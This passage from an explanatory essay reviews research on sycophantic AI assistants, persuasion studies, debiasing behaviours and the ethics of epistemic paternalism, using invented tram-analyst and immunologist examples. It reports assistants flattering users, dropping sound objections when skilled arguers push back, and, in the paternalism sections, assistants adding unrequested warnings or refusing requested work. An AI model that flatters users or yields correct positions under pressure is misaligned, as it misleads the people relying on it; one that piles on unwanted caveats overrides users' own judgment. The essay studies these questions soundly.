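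Weekly users moved further from their first leanings than other people did. This is somewhat reassuring, because a sycophantic assistant has the most chances to mislead its heaviest users. But it was the only clear difference among several comparisons, and it disappeared when the assistant was instructed to build up the user's confidence. Frequent use is also not a measure of ability. Weekly users found the chats more useful and enjoyable, so they may have moved further because they paid more attention.

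The comprehension questions come closer to measuring ability. Participants got at least one wrong in 9% of cases. The chat seemed to moderate their choices more in those cases, perhaps because people who had misunderstood a task had more to learn about it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Errors were also counted per task, not per person, so the same participant could be in one group for the tax bill and the other for the coffee.

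Neither comparison gives much support to the steering hypothesis, which predicts that able people will use the chat to strengthen their first leaning. People who understood a task moved away from their first leaning, though perhaps by less than others did. The subgroup tables do not break results down by education, an obvious further comparison given that 59% of the sample had a college degree.

In the live-chat experiment on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues adjusted their results for gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it, and the effect of endorsement barely changed. A chance imbalance in those traits therefore did not produce the effect, but its size may still have varied between people. For example, people who used AI often felt no more or less in the right on average than others, but that would also be true if endorsement had swayed them more and disapproval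 had humbled them more. To find out whether the effect varies with a trait, researchers have to estimate it separately at different levels of that trait.

### Knowing how well one has done

An able user might protect herself by knowing the limits of her own competence. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews evidence that assistants interfere with this self-knowledge. In the central study, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people in one experiment and 452 in another solve logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the norm for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

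Without assistance, the people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, this effect weakened or disappeared among people who used the model, and good performers no longer judged themselves much more accurately than poor ones.

Able people appear to lose an advantage in self-knowledge over others, but this may partly reflect how people were sorted. If a model does much of the work, a high score no longer shows that someone is able, so sorting people by their assisted scores groups skilled people with those who copied well. A clean comparison would sort people by their scores on a test taken without AI.

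People who misjudge their own ability can also rely on an assistant too little. Koch describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken. Even if the assistant doesn't flatter her, the analyst could ask it to check her model, read that the model has double-counted the bus passengers, and decide that she knows her own forecast better than a chatbot does.

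Knowing about AI might help where general ability does not, but the evidence suggests people cannot easily tell whether they know enough. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using language models in a science task. Students' ratings of their own AI skills and self-monitoring did not predict how they managed the tool or how well they did. The paper urges caution about these null results because questionnaires may measure perceived competence and miss what people do in practice.

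The last row of the table above fits with this. People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary assistant almost exactly as others did. Being able to name the problem may not be enough to change how someone reads a reply. Or they may have had little to correct, because that assistant's advice was useful on balance.

### Arguing an assistant out of its objection

Skilled arguers might be better than others at getting an assistant to back down from a good objection. This part of the steering hypothesis is easier to test than the rest because it concerns only what the assistant does.

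*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as the users. These simulated users held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants on 38 topics, from abortion to the shape of the Earth, and another model judged which side the assistant had taken by the end.

The typical assistant sided with the simulated user, whichever side the user took, on 50% of topics when the user stated its view and asked for the assistant's opinion. This rose to 79% when the user argued for its view and never asked for an opinion. A person who enjoys arguing and is good at it may therefore get more agreement than someone who just asks, even apart from any effect of the quality of their points.

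Nogueira and colleagues tested whether that quality mattered by having three models of different strength argue against the same assistants. They first found which position each assistant reached with an undecided user. The table shows how often the assistant ended up agreeing with the arguing model.

| Model playing the user | Assistant had been neutral | Assistant had held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
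| Claude Opus 4.6 (strongest) | 84% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 59% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77% | 59% |

Almost any arguer could persuade an assistant with no opinion, but when the assistant held the opposite view, the strongest model won about 12 percentage points more often than the weakest. Steering predicts this result. It matters for the analyst because the useful reply would be one that disagrees with her. If she answered the objection about bus passengers with a polished case for her ridership model, the assistant might drop an objection that it would have maintained with a less skilled user.

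The evidence is weak that the arguing model's strength matters more against a committed assistant than against a neutral one. The gap between the strongest and weakest arguing models was about 12 points against committed assistants and 6 against neutral ones. The margin of error on that 6-point difference is roughly 14 points either way, treating the conversations as independent. The choice of assistant mattered far more than the strength of the arguing model. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave up an opinion in only 6% to 27% of conversations, whichever model was arguing.

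The simulation has serious limits as a stand-in for people. A strong language model differs from a weak one in knowledge and fluency, and that may not resemble the difference between two people with different scores on Raven's matrices. The results are also noisy, since repeating conversations with identical settings produced the same verdict only 79% of the time. The most important limit is that the simulated user had no belief to entrench, so the study can show who wins the argument but not whether winning makes a person surer. An assistant is also sometimes right to yield to a better argument, though yielding is a problem when the conclusion is still wrong.

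### Professionals

Experts have subject knowledge, an advantage that none of these tests measures. An experienced transport forecaster might routinely ask about existing bus passengers. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch describes, people who were more confident in their own abilities said they evaluated and steered AI output more actively, and those who trusted the AI more said they thought less critically about it. These findings are self-reported, and confidence is an imperfect guide to expertise.

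Other results are less reassuring. Human experts passed most of the slanted AI-written reports that Miao and colleagues showed them. They could judge whether each choice was defensible, but a report does not list the analyses its author tried and dropped. Experience only partly protected the tournament debaters, who had prepared without an assistant.

Skill may also fade as people rely on AI. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study suggesting that repeated reliance on AI recommendations can make endoscopists worse at diagnosis without them. Koch reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students, in which those who had practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% worse without it than students who had never had one. If checking an assistant's work depends on skill, able users could become less protected after a few years of letting it do the work. Neither study involved people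 with a conclusion to defend, so they are only indirect evidence about motivated reasoning.

### What a decisive test would need

To settle whether able users are affected more or less than others, an experiment that compared one-sided requests, neutral questions and no assistant would have to recruit people who want a particular answer to be true and measure their ability beforehand. *Just the Facts* (2026), on AI dialogues that argue against conspiracy theories, illustrates why the timing matters. An earlier experiment had measured participants' open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so an association between open-mindedness and the drop in belief could have meant either that open-minded people responded more or that the conversation made people more open-minded.

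To distinguish levelling from steering, a study should also have some participants read an identical brief while others write their own requests and can ask follow-up questions. If able people become more entrenched only when they run the conversation, steering is the likely reason. If less able people change more in both conditions, and those who could think of the fewest reasons beforehand change most, levelling is the likely reason. Having a hostile questioner challenge participants at the end could show whether the able users' new confidence lasts because they can defend it.

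The researchers would also have to choose a scale before seeing the results, because the same data could support either hypothesis depending on the scale. Suppose low scorers go from 50% to 60% confidence and high scorers from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the low scorers have changed twice as much. In odds, the high scorers have changed proportionally more, from 9:1 to 19:1, compared with 1:1 to 1.5:1 for the low scorers.

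The main obstacle is the number of people. Suppose each person gives one answer and effects are in standard deviations. If half of N people get the assistant and half do not, the standard error of the difference between them is 2/√N. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, if the effect is 2.8 times its standard error. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 to clear it four times in five.) For an effect of 0.2:

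N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 784

To compare the effect in high and low scorers, researchers have to divide the same people into four groups. Each effect is then estimated from half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances. The standard error doubles to 4/√N, so researchers need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

| What the study has to detect | Calculation | People needed |
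|---|---|---|
| An overall effect of 0.2 | (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² | About 780 |
| A difference of 0.2 between high and low scorers | (4 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² | About 3,100 |
| A difference of 0.1 between high and low scorers | (4 × 2.8 ÷ 0.1)² | About 12,500 |

A difference of 0.2 between low and high scorers would be large, nearly as big as the ordinary assistant's average effect in the thirty decisions. The effect might be, for example, 0.1 in low scorers and 0.3 in high scorers. If the true effects were 0.15 and 0.25, a difference of only 0.1, the study would need the 12,500.

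Asking each person for several answers makes differences easier to detect, and Conlon and Schwardmann gave each person ten tasks. But the margins of error in their comparison by comprehension errors imply that it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.33 or more, twice the one they found. That null result is therefore very weak evidence about whether ability matters.

These figures also apply only if "high scorers" means the top half. If it means the top tenth, which is closer to what most people would call highly intelligent, an ordinary sample would need about 8,700 people to detect a difference of 0.2, because so few of them would be high scorers. Screening people first and recruiting equal numbers of high scorers and others would bring that back down to about 3,100.

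## Assistant behaviours that could reduce the bias

Developers can change how assistants reply before knowing whether assistants entrench able users more than other users. The table lists seven candidate behaviours, the premise each one targets and what each might look like in a reply to the tram analyst.

| Behaviour | Premise it attacks | In a reply to the tram analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the strongest opposing consideration | Support makes users surer without making them more accurate | Points out that her model may count bus passengers as new riders |
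| Asking what would change the user's mind | People reason towards conclusions they want | Asks what share of riders coming from buses would make her revise the forecast |
| Treating a statement as an open question | Assistants supply support for the user's side | Assesses the forecast when she says that it is sound |
| Broadening a narrow query | Assistants supply support for the user's side | Includes the lines that fell short when she asks why so many beat their forecasts |
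| Holding a position until given new evidence | Assistants supply support for the user's side | Keeps the objection about buses until she produces passenger data |
| Stating confidence | Support makes users surer without making them more accurate | Calls double-counting likely but its size unknown |
| Marking a requested brief as one-sided | Support makes users surer without making them more accurate | Tells her that the list omits failed lines and that nobody has checked her model |

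### Considering the opposite

The idea of offering an opposing consideration predates chatbots. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments covered how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

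If an assistant ends the analyst's list by advising her to keep an open mind, she will probably feel that she already does. A sentence about bus passengers gives her a specific way she could be wrong. Perkins's students also found most of their best objections only after an interviewer pressed them for some.

An assistant can easily choose the wrong objection, though. It might warn the analyst that construction costs could rise when she has already allowed for that. If her forecast were sound, a forceful but mistaken objection could lead her to abandon it. Presenting several viewpoints can also make a bad idea look respectable. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that strong believers in conspiracy theories tend to respond well to news chatbots that present balanced viewpoints. That is useful if the chatbot then gives them good evidence,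 but they may just like seeing their theory treated as one reasonable view among several.

The framing of an objection matters too. The chatbots in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* gave the same accurate facts but framed them in pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. When the framing clashed with a participant's values, the message consistently backfired. An analyst who cares about public transport might dismiss the point about bus passengers if the assistant framed it as a complaint about wasting taxpayers' money.

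### Conspiracy theories and specific facts

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tested whether a chatbot could argue people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4, which tailored its counterevidence to what they had written. According to SuchScience's *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots*, belief fell by 20% on average. The 774 people in the first experiment started at an average of 83.8 points, so a 20% fall would be about 17 points.

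PsyPost reports that the effect lasted at least two months, though it wrongly describes the 20% as the share of participants who changed. The comparison group had a general conversation with a chatbot, so chatting with one doesn't by itself explain the drop.

SuchScience reports that the effect was similar at all levels of education. This is mildly encouraging for highly intelligent users, but education is a crude measure of intelligence, and the participants were not preparing to defend their theories in public.

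Later experiments suggest that the facts are mainly responsible for the effect. *Just the Facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further and concludes that they work despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI. In an experiment with 1,224 people, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and belief in it also fell substantially.

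Using an AI to challenge people's beliefs has limits. When participants in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had reason to see the model as politically biased, they found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* tested a three-round conversation about a highly politicised theory, but its 25 participants were too few to show much either way. Researchers who ran another persuasion study wrote in Tech Policy Press that it seems "overly optimistic" to expect people who cling to false beliefs to change after one conversation.

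A bigger limit for the analyst is that conspiracy theories are old and public. People have spent decades writing rebuttals to claims about the moon landing, and language models are trained on many of them. Nobody has written a rebuttal of her forecast, so an assistant would have to find the error on its own.

### Who should argue for which side

An assistant can also challenge a user by debating her, or by asking her to argue against her own view. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, a study of 527 Americans. Some participants defended their real opinion on a political question, such as whether all voters should be able to vote by mail, while GPT-5.1 took the other side. Others played devil's advocate while GPT-5.1 defended their real opinion. A small group wrote essays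 without an AI.

People who defended their own side moved about 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposite view than people who played devil's advocate, although classroom studies had led the researchers to expect the reverse. The gap between how they rated the two camps also narrowed more. Defending their own side against the AI shifted their opinions 0.43 standard deviations more than defending it in an essay. Having an AI partner gave devil's advocates no such advantage. The comparisons with essays are shaky because only 58 people wrote one.

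Zhu and colleagues suggest that devil's advocates became less inclined to reconsider their real opinion after a knowledgeable chatbot defended it well. If so, an eloquent case for what someone already believes can undo the benefit of making them argue against it. That would be worrying for the tram analyst, who received such a case without having to argue against it. But about 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against the AI as instructed, which probably also weakened the effect of the exercise.

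A collaborative tone helped people playing devil's advocate but made little difference to people defending their own side. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which how a chatbot challenged people seemed to matter more. A chatbot that acknowledged and paraphrased people's views and asked questions made those views less extreme and improved how people felt about those who disagreed with them.

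Some of these benefits may be brief. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people's feelings about the opposing camp had returned to their earlier level by the start of a second session two weeks later, although that session was about a different topic. The devil's advocates became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives between the sessions, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

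### Asking what would change the user's mind

If the analyst tells the assistant on Friday that she would revise her forecast if more than 20% of riders came from buses, she will find it harder to explain away a figure of 40% on Monday. By asking what would change her forecast, the assistant asks her to set the standard before she knows whether the forecast meets it. This addresses her wish to reach a particular conclusion more directly than a counterargument does.

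The evidence that assistants can reduce motivated reasoning is indirect. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) used a chatbot that encourages people to examine their reasons for believing conspiracy theories. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Baten and Mahjabin, 2026) reports that reflective conversations can increase people's recognition that their beliefs may be wrong. But someone can become humbler about her beliefs in general and remain just as sure of a particular forecast.

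A skilled user can also easily evade the question by naming a test that she knows she will pass, or one that nobody could run before Monday. To prevent this, the assistant could itself propose the test and ask her to predict the result.

### Answering a wider question

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, show how much difference an assistant can make by rewording a user's question. A user who asks which proven health risks the food additive MSG has is assuming that there are some. A more neutral version asks for current evidence on the health effects of small doses. Kim and Torr found that leading questions strongly affected how accurately language models answered. They also argue that no single correction works for every question, because the same adjustment can be too weak for one and too strong for another.

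An assistant can treat a statement in the same way. If the analyst writes that her forecast is sound, the assistant can consider whether it is, without assuming she is right. Instructions greatly affect whether an assistant does this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini accepted users' assumptions without question in 50% of replies on tests of social sycophancy. When they told it to put accuracy first, the rate fell to 20%.

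The best evidence that wider information helps people is Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing experiment, in which random examples helped more than examples chosen to disprove a guess. A fair sample of tram lines might therefore help the analyst more than a list of failures, because it would show her how often forecasts like hers turn out right.

Broadening a question can also annoy someone who wanted a narrow answer. A doctor who asks about a drug's side effects may already know its benefits. The assistant could answer the narrow question first, then add the broader context in a sentence or two.

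Users can also learn to question their own requests. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. When a suggested prompt left out important information, 52% of pupils who had attended the workshop used it anyway, compared with 67% of those who had not. Among the pupils who used it, those who had attended were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The pupils also had no preferred answer to defend.

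### Making the figures easier to compare

Some errors might disappear if people could see the answer more easily. Yu and Opfer tested this by showing some of their 1,000 participants the gun-control and skin-cream data as two number lines of equal length, one above the other. On each line, green marked the share of cases that got better and red the share that got worse, so participants could compare the coloured parts without doing any division.

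Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table, an improvement of 13 percentage points. The "75 percent greater accuracy" in the abstract is actually an increase in the odds of a correct answer. The improvement was about the same for political and non-political data, and the lines did not reduce the effect of politics on people's answers.

Gustafsson and colleagues got a stronger result by adding percentages, which nearly removed the bias in people high in authoritarianism. An assistant could easily do both when a user shares data. Neither would have prevented the analyst's mistake, though, because she made it when deciding whom to count as a new rider.

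### Holding a position and what it costs

Pointing out the analyst's mistake will do little good if the assistant gives way as soon as she objects. Naveed and Fain compared four assistants, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version had instructions to correct mistakes directly, point out flaws without being asked, admit uncertainty and change its position only for a good reason. The default version had no extra instructions, and the other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

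The researchers first asked all four assistants a set of factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the assistants.

| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | Discussions in which the person's confidence fell |
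|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

On a separate knowledge test without pressure, all four scored 53% or 54%. The instructions therefore changed how the model responded when a user disagreed, not its knowledge. But an assistant that never changed its answer would also do well under this kind of pressure, because the simulated user was wrong. A fuller test would include users with good objections.

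People found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the default. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. The two sycophantic versions were not significantly more popular than the default, perhaps because the default was already quite sycophantic.

The effect on people's confidence is harder to interpret. Confidence rose on average, and the average change did not differ significantly between assistants. Falls in confidence were more common with the accuracy-first version than with the default, but the overall test for differences among the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Falls were also more common with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default, which is odd if frank disagreement caused them. Because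 these policy questions have no agreed answers, nobody can tell whether people who became less sure were better informed.

The accuracy-first assistant was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects. Tech and Social Cohesion describes chatbots that suggest an assistant can disagree more pleasantly than this one did.

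A study by Hall and Hart (2026) in *Computers in Human Behavior* found a similar conflict. As Lee describes it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it or an ordinary one. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer, more thoughtful replies and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. The study did not test whether anyone made a better decision, and participants' feeling that they had learned more is weak evidence that they had.

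People also enjoyed Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots less and were less willing to use them again, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. A company that chose its default chatbot by user satisfaction or repeat use would therefore have a reason to avoid a disagreeable one.

Changing an assistant's behaviour seems fairly easy. Lee describes a test at Georgia Tech in which eight models held 1,280 simulated conversations with users who had delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 74%. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have been better off.

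### Confidence and labels

Stating confidence helps only if it covers the conclusion the user is drawing. An assistant could be 99% sure that each tram line on the analyst's list beat its forecast, and she might take this as support for her own line. It would be more useful to tell her that the examples are accurate but provide little evidence about her city. Claims the assistant calls 80% likely also have to be true about 80% of the time.

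A conversational tone can weaken such statements. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machines, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers helped restore some scepticism. A link to the passenger survey might therefore help the analyst more than a friendly "I could be wrong".

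The case for labelling a requested brief rests mostly on theory. Informed users did better in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, but knowing that their side had been assigned at random did not protect the tournament debaters. A general label such as "this is one-sided" may do little, since the analyst already knows she asked for a one-sided brief. She would learn more from a label that lists what is missing, for example that the assistant left out the lines of argument that fell short and did not check her model.

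### Which behaviours suit able users

Considering the opposite can work even for people who know a subject well, at least when they produce the opposing arguments themselves and their reputations don't depend on the answer. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the pull that a suggested number has on a person's own estimate. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less affected by it.

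Perkins's interviews are a reason for caution, because listing objections seemed to make some of the higher-scoring students surer of their original view, though the numbers were tiny.

An able user who can answer every objection she hears may even be right to become surer. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that her forecast is sound. She asks for the strongest objection and gets only one about construction costs, which she can easily answer. If she believes that the assistant would have found a serious flaw in 80% of unsound forecasts, and would never raise one against a sound forecast, her confidence should rise:

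0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 92%

But if the assistant looked only briefly and would have found a flaw in just 20% of unsound forecasts, the figure should be much lower:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 74%

An assistant that calls a weak objection the strongest one could leave an able user worse off than if it had offered none, because most of her new confidence would come from overestimating how hard it had searched for objections. The assistant should tell her what it checked and admit if it never saw relevant material, such as her spreadsheet.

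Able users probably benefit most from objections they can test themselves, because they have the skill to run the test and a result is harder to argue away than an opinion. It is also more important for an assistant to hold its position with these users if stronger arguers are better at talking it out of a view, as the simulations by Nogueira and colleagues suggest. Number lines are a lower priority because many able users can already do the division. None of the studies of assistants described here compared these behaviours in people of high and low ability, so this ranking is a judgement.

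### A scientist asks for a defence of her theory

Suppose an immunologist believes that a gut bacterium protects children against asthma. In her study of 1,000 children, 6% of those who had the bacterium as babies later developed asthma, compared with 15% of those who did not. Before presenting the work at a conference, she asks an assistant for the best defence of her theory. She has worked on the idea for years, and Greenwald (1986) observed that people's early hypotheses have "a decided advantage in the judgment process".

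A bad reply might read:

> Your theory is very well supported. Children without the bacterium were more than twice as likely to develop asthma. You tested for the bacterium years before the diagnoses, so the asthma can't have caused its absence. Animal experiments suggest a plausible mechanism, and the studies that found no effect were too small to detect one. Correlation does not prove causation, but you have a strong case.

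Most of this could be true. The one objection is so general that she has probably answered it dozens of times, and answering it again may make her more confident.

A better reply would still give her the defence she asked for:

> Here is the one-sided case you asked for, though I haven't seen your data. Children without the bacterium were more than twice as likely to develop asthma, you tested for the bacterium years before the diagnoses, and animal experiments suggest a plausible mechanism. I think the most serious objection is antibiotics. Babies with bad chest infections often receive antibiotics, which can kill gut bacteria. Those babies may also be more likely to develop asthma anyway, so you could see this difference even if the bacterium doesn't protect against asthma. I think this is a real possibility, but I can't tell how much of the difference it explains without the prescription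 records. You could check by looking separately at children who did and did not have antibiotics. Before you do, what result would make you doubt the theory?

The immunologist answers that she would doubt it if the difference disappeared within both groups. Then she runs the comparison, with these invented results:

| Children | Asthma among those with the bacterium | Asthma among those without it |
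|---|---|---|
| No antibiotics | 32 of 640 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Antibiotics | 10 of 40 (25%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| All | 42 of 680 (6%) | 48 of 320 (15%) |

Within each group, the bacterium makes no difference. It looked protective only because most of the children who had it had never taken antibiotics. She has already said what this result would mean, and the percentages make it hard to misread.

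She might instead refuse to run the comparison and reply that reviewers always bring up antibiotics. That reply adds no information about the children, so the assistant should politely maintain its objection without repeating its full explanation. If she replies that she excluded every child who had taken antibiotics before she collected the samples, the assistant should withdraw the objection, and she can add the exclusion to her defence.

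## When pushing back becomes paternalism

The assistant raised an objection the immunologist had not asked for, for her own good. Doctors have used the same excuse for keeping bad news from patients. An assistant could have no right to raise an unrequested objection, even a useful one.

### What counts as interference

Gerald Dworkin sets out the usual conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he thinks it will benefit her. A man who hides a friend's car keys so that she will get more exercise meets all three.

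Epistemic paternalism is interfering with how someone inquires in order to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991, with courts as one of his examples. Judges keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, partly because jurors might give it too much weight. Goldman argued that withholding evidence can be right when it helps people reach the truth. In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended a general policy of interfering with people's inquiries to improve their beliefs, whether or not they consent. He thinks people cannot rely on themselves to improve their own thinking, and research on the bias blind spot gives this view some support.

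Suppose an assistant writes the tram analyst's list and adds a sentence about bus passengers. The purpose condition is at least partly met, because the sentence is there to improve her beliefs. But it also protects the taxpayers who would pay for the line, and on a strict reading of Dworkin's "only", that second reason means it isn't paternalism. The consent condition is met because she has not agreed to the objection, and Dworkin's definition does not require that she refused it.

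That leaves interference, where the case for calling the sentence paternalistic is weak. The sentence gives her information and takes away no option, since she still has the whole list and can go into Monday's meeting as she planned. But if the assistant refused to write the list until she had checked the bus figures, it would be imposing a condition on her for her own good. It would be worse to leave out her best argument, or to quietly write a weak brief so that she would lose confidence in the forecast. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference. After a refusal, she would at least know to look elsewhere, but she would have no reason to suspect the weak brief.

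Elizabeth Jackson argues that epistemic paternalism includes more than withholding evidence. An assistant could give the analyst every argument she asked for and still interfere by burying them under three pages of warnings.

Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) more directly challenges the idea that adding information is harmless. Tsai argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to manage her own affairs, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. Someone who has just got engaged might reasonably resent a friend who sends her divorce statistics, even if they are accurate. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that giving people reasons can be wrong, but argues that what makes it wrong is acting against their will. On that view, the sentence about bus passengers could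 be fine in the assistant's first reply and objectionable after the analyst has asked it to stop.

Never disagreeing with someone can also be disrespectful. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats giving people reasons as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* holds that paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgment for another's. A specific objection leaves the analyst to judge for herself, while a general reminder that forecasts can be wrong mostly conveys doubt that she has considered that possibility.

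Joel Feinberg's "soft paternalism" suggests a limit on pushing back. It permits informing someone who is not choosing fully voluntarily, or pointing out a flaw in her reasoning, but if she then makes a voluntary choice, she is entitled to have it respected. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a passer-by who cannot warn him in time may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. The analyst can understand her assistant and is in no immediate danger, so a warning is enough.

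### Five people who want one side

When a lawyer asks for a brief, an assistant may make it as one-sided as the rules allow, because her opponent will attack it and a judge will hear both sides. Including her client's weaknesses in the brief would serve her badly, but the assistant can list them in a separate note, as a good junior lawyer would. It may not invent a precedent. Many courts also require lawyers to disclose binding precedents that go against them, so the assistant should tell her if it finds one.

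A debater who asks for a practice speech may not believe any of it, because someone else assigned her side. Her opponents will also answer her, so the assistant can simply write the speech. Offering likely rebuttals is ordinary good service because they would help her win, and it needs no paternalistic justification. Debaters in real tournaments came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side. She might like to know this, but an assistant has no reason to attach that warning to every speech.

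A researcher defending her theory believes it, and her readers may believe it too. She presumably wants to be right, and an objection helps her with that. Dworkin describes a "weak" paternalism that interferes only with poorly chosen means to a person's own ends. Pointing out a confounding factor is milder, since it forces nothing on her. The assistant may include one serious objection with the defence. If she still decides to present the theory, the assistant should help her present it well, but not help her hide a result she knows contradicts it.

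When an investor wants to justify shares he has already bought, how far the assistant should push back depends mainly on whether he can still sell them. If he can, he will probably treat reasons for having bought them as reasons to keep them. The assistant may write the list he wants and add that what he paid has no bearing on whether the shares are worth holding now, but it should not nag him to sell. If he is locked in for five years, criticism can help only with his next purchase, and one offer to discuss that is enough. If he wants to use the list to persuade his sister to invest, a warning about the risks is for her benefit too.

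The last person has submitted a grant application and writes that he knows it has problems, can't change it now and just wants reassurance. Criticism would do him little good. The assistant can truthfully tell him that he finished on time, that most applicants feel like this and that one rejection would not end his career. It doesn't have to mention the weak third section, because staying silent about a flaw he has chosen not to discuss doesn't deceive him. But it shouldn't tell him that the section is excellent or that he will get the money. If the deadline is actually tomorrow and a required form is missing, it should tell him, since he asked only for reassurance because he thought nothing could be done.

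The analyst's situation is most like the researcher's. Her colleague could in principle argue the other side, as the lawyer's opponent does, but he doesn't know about the bus passengers either, and no judge will be at the meeting.

### The argument for pushing back

The case for raising an unrequested objection has four premises:

1. The user may have made a mistake that she would want to know about.
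2. The assistant can find such mistakes often enough to be worth hearing.
3. Hearing an objection costs her little.
4. She remains free to ignore it.

If all four hold, the assistant should raise the objection unless she has asked it not to.

An expert can dispute the first premise, because people seldom type out everything they know. The analyst might have subtracted the bus passengers in another spreadsheet. Sunstein makes a similar point in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, where he says that people who reject well-meant steering may have good reasons and might know best how to live their own lives. The assistant can't know about the other spreadsheet, so this isn't a reason to keep quiet, but it is a reason to ask whether she has already removed the bus passengers instead of announcing that her model is wrong.

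The second premise depends on the assistant's judgment, which may be wrong. Goldman's judge knows the rules of evidence and has seen many trials, but an assistant may have only four sentences about a forecast to go on. The risk of error is greatest when someone has told the assistant to find fault, because an assistant that must always object will sometimes make up an objection. When models were asked for brutal criticism, they nearly always misjudged results that showed a real effect.

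How much an objection costs depends on how often the user has to hear it. Let q be the chance that it exposes a real mistake she has missed, B the time she saves by catching that mistake, and c the time it takes to read the objection. Let m be the chance that a mistaken objection makes her abandon sound work, and L the time she would lose by doing so. The objection is worth raising if:

q × B > c + (1 − q) × m × L

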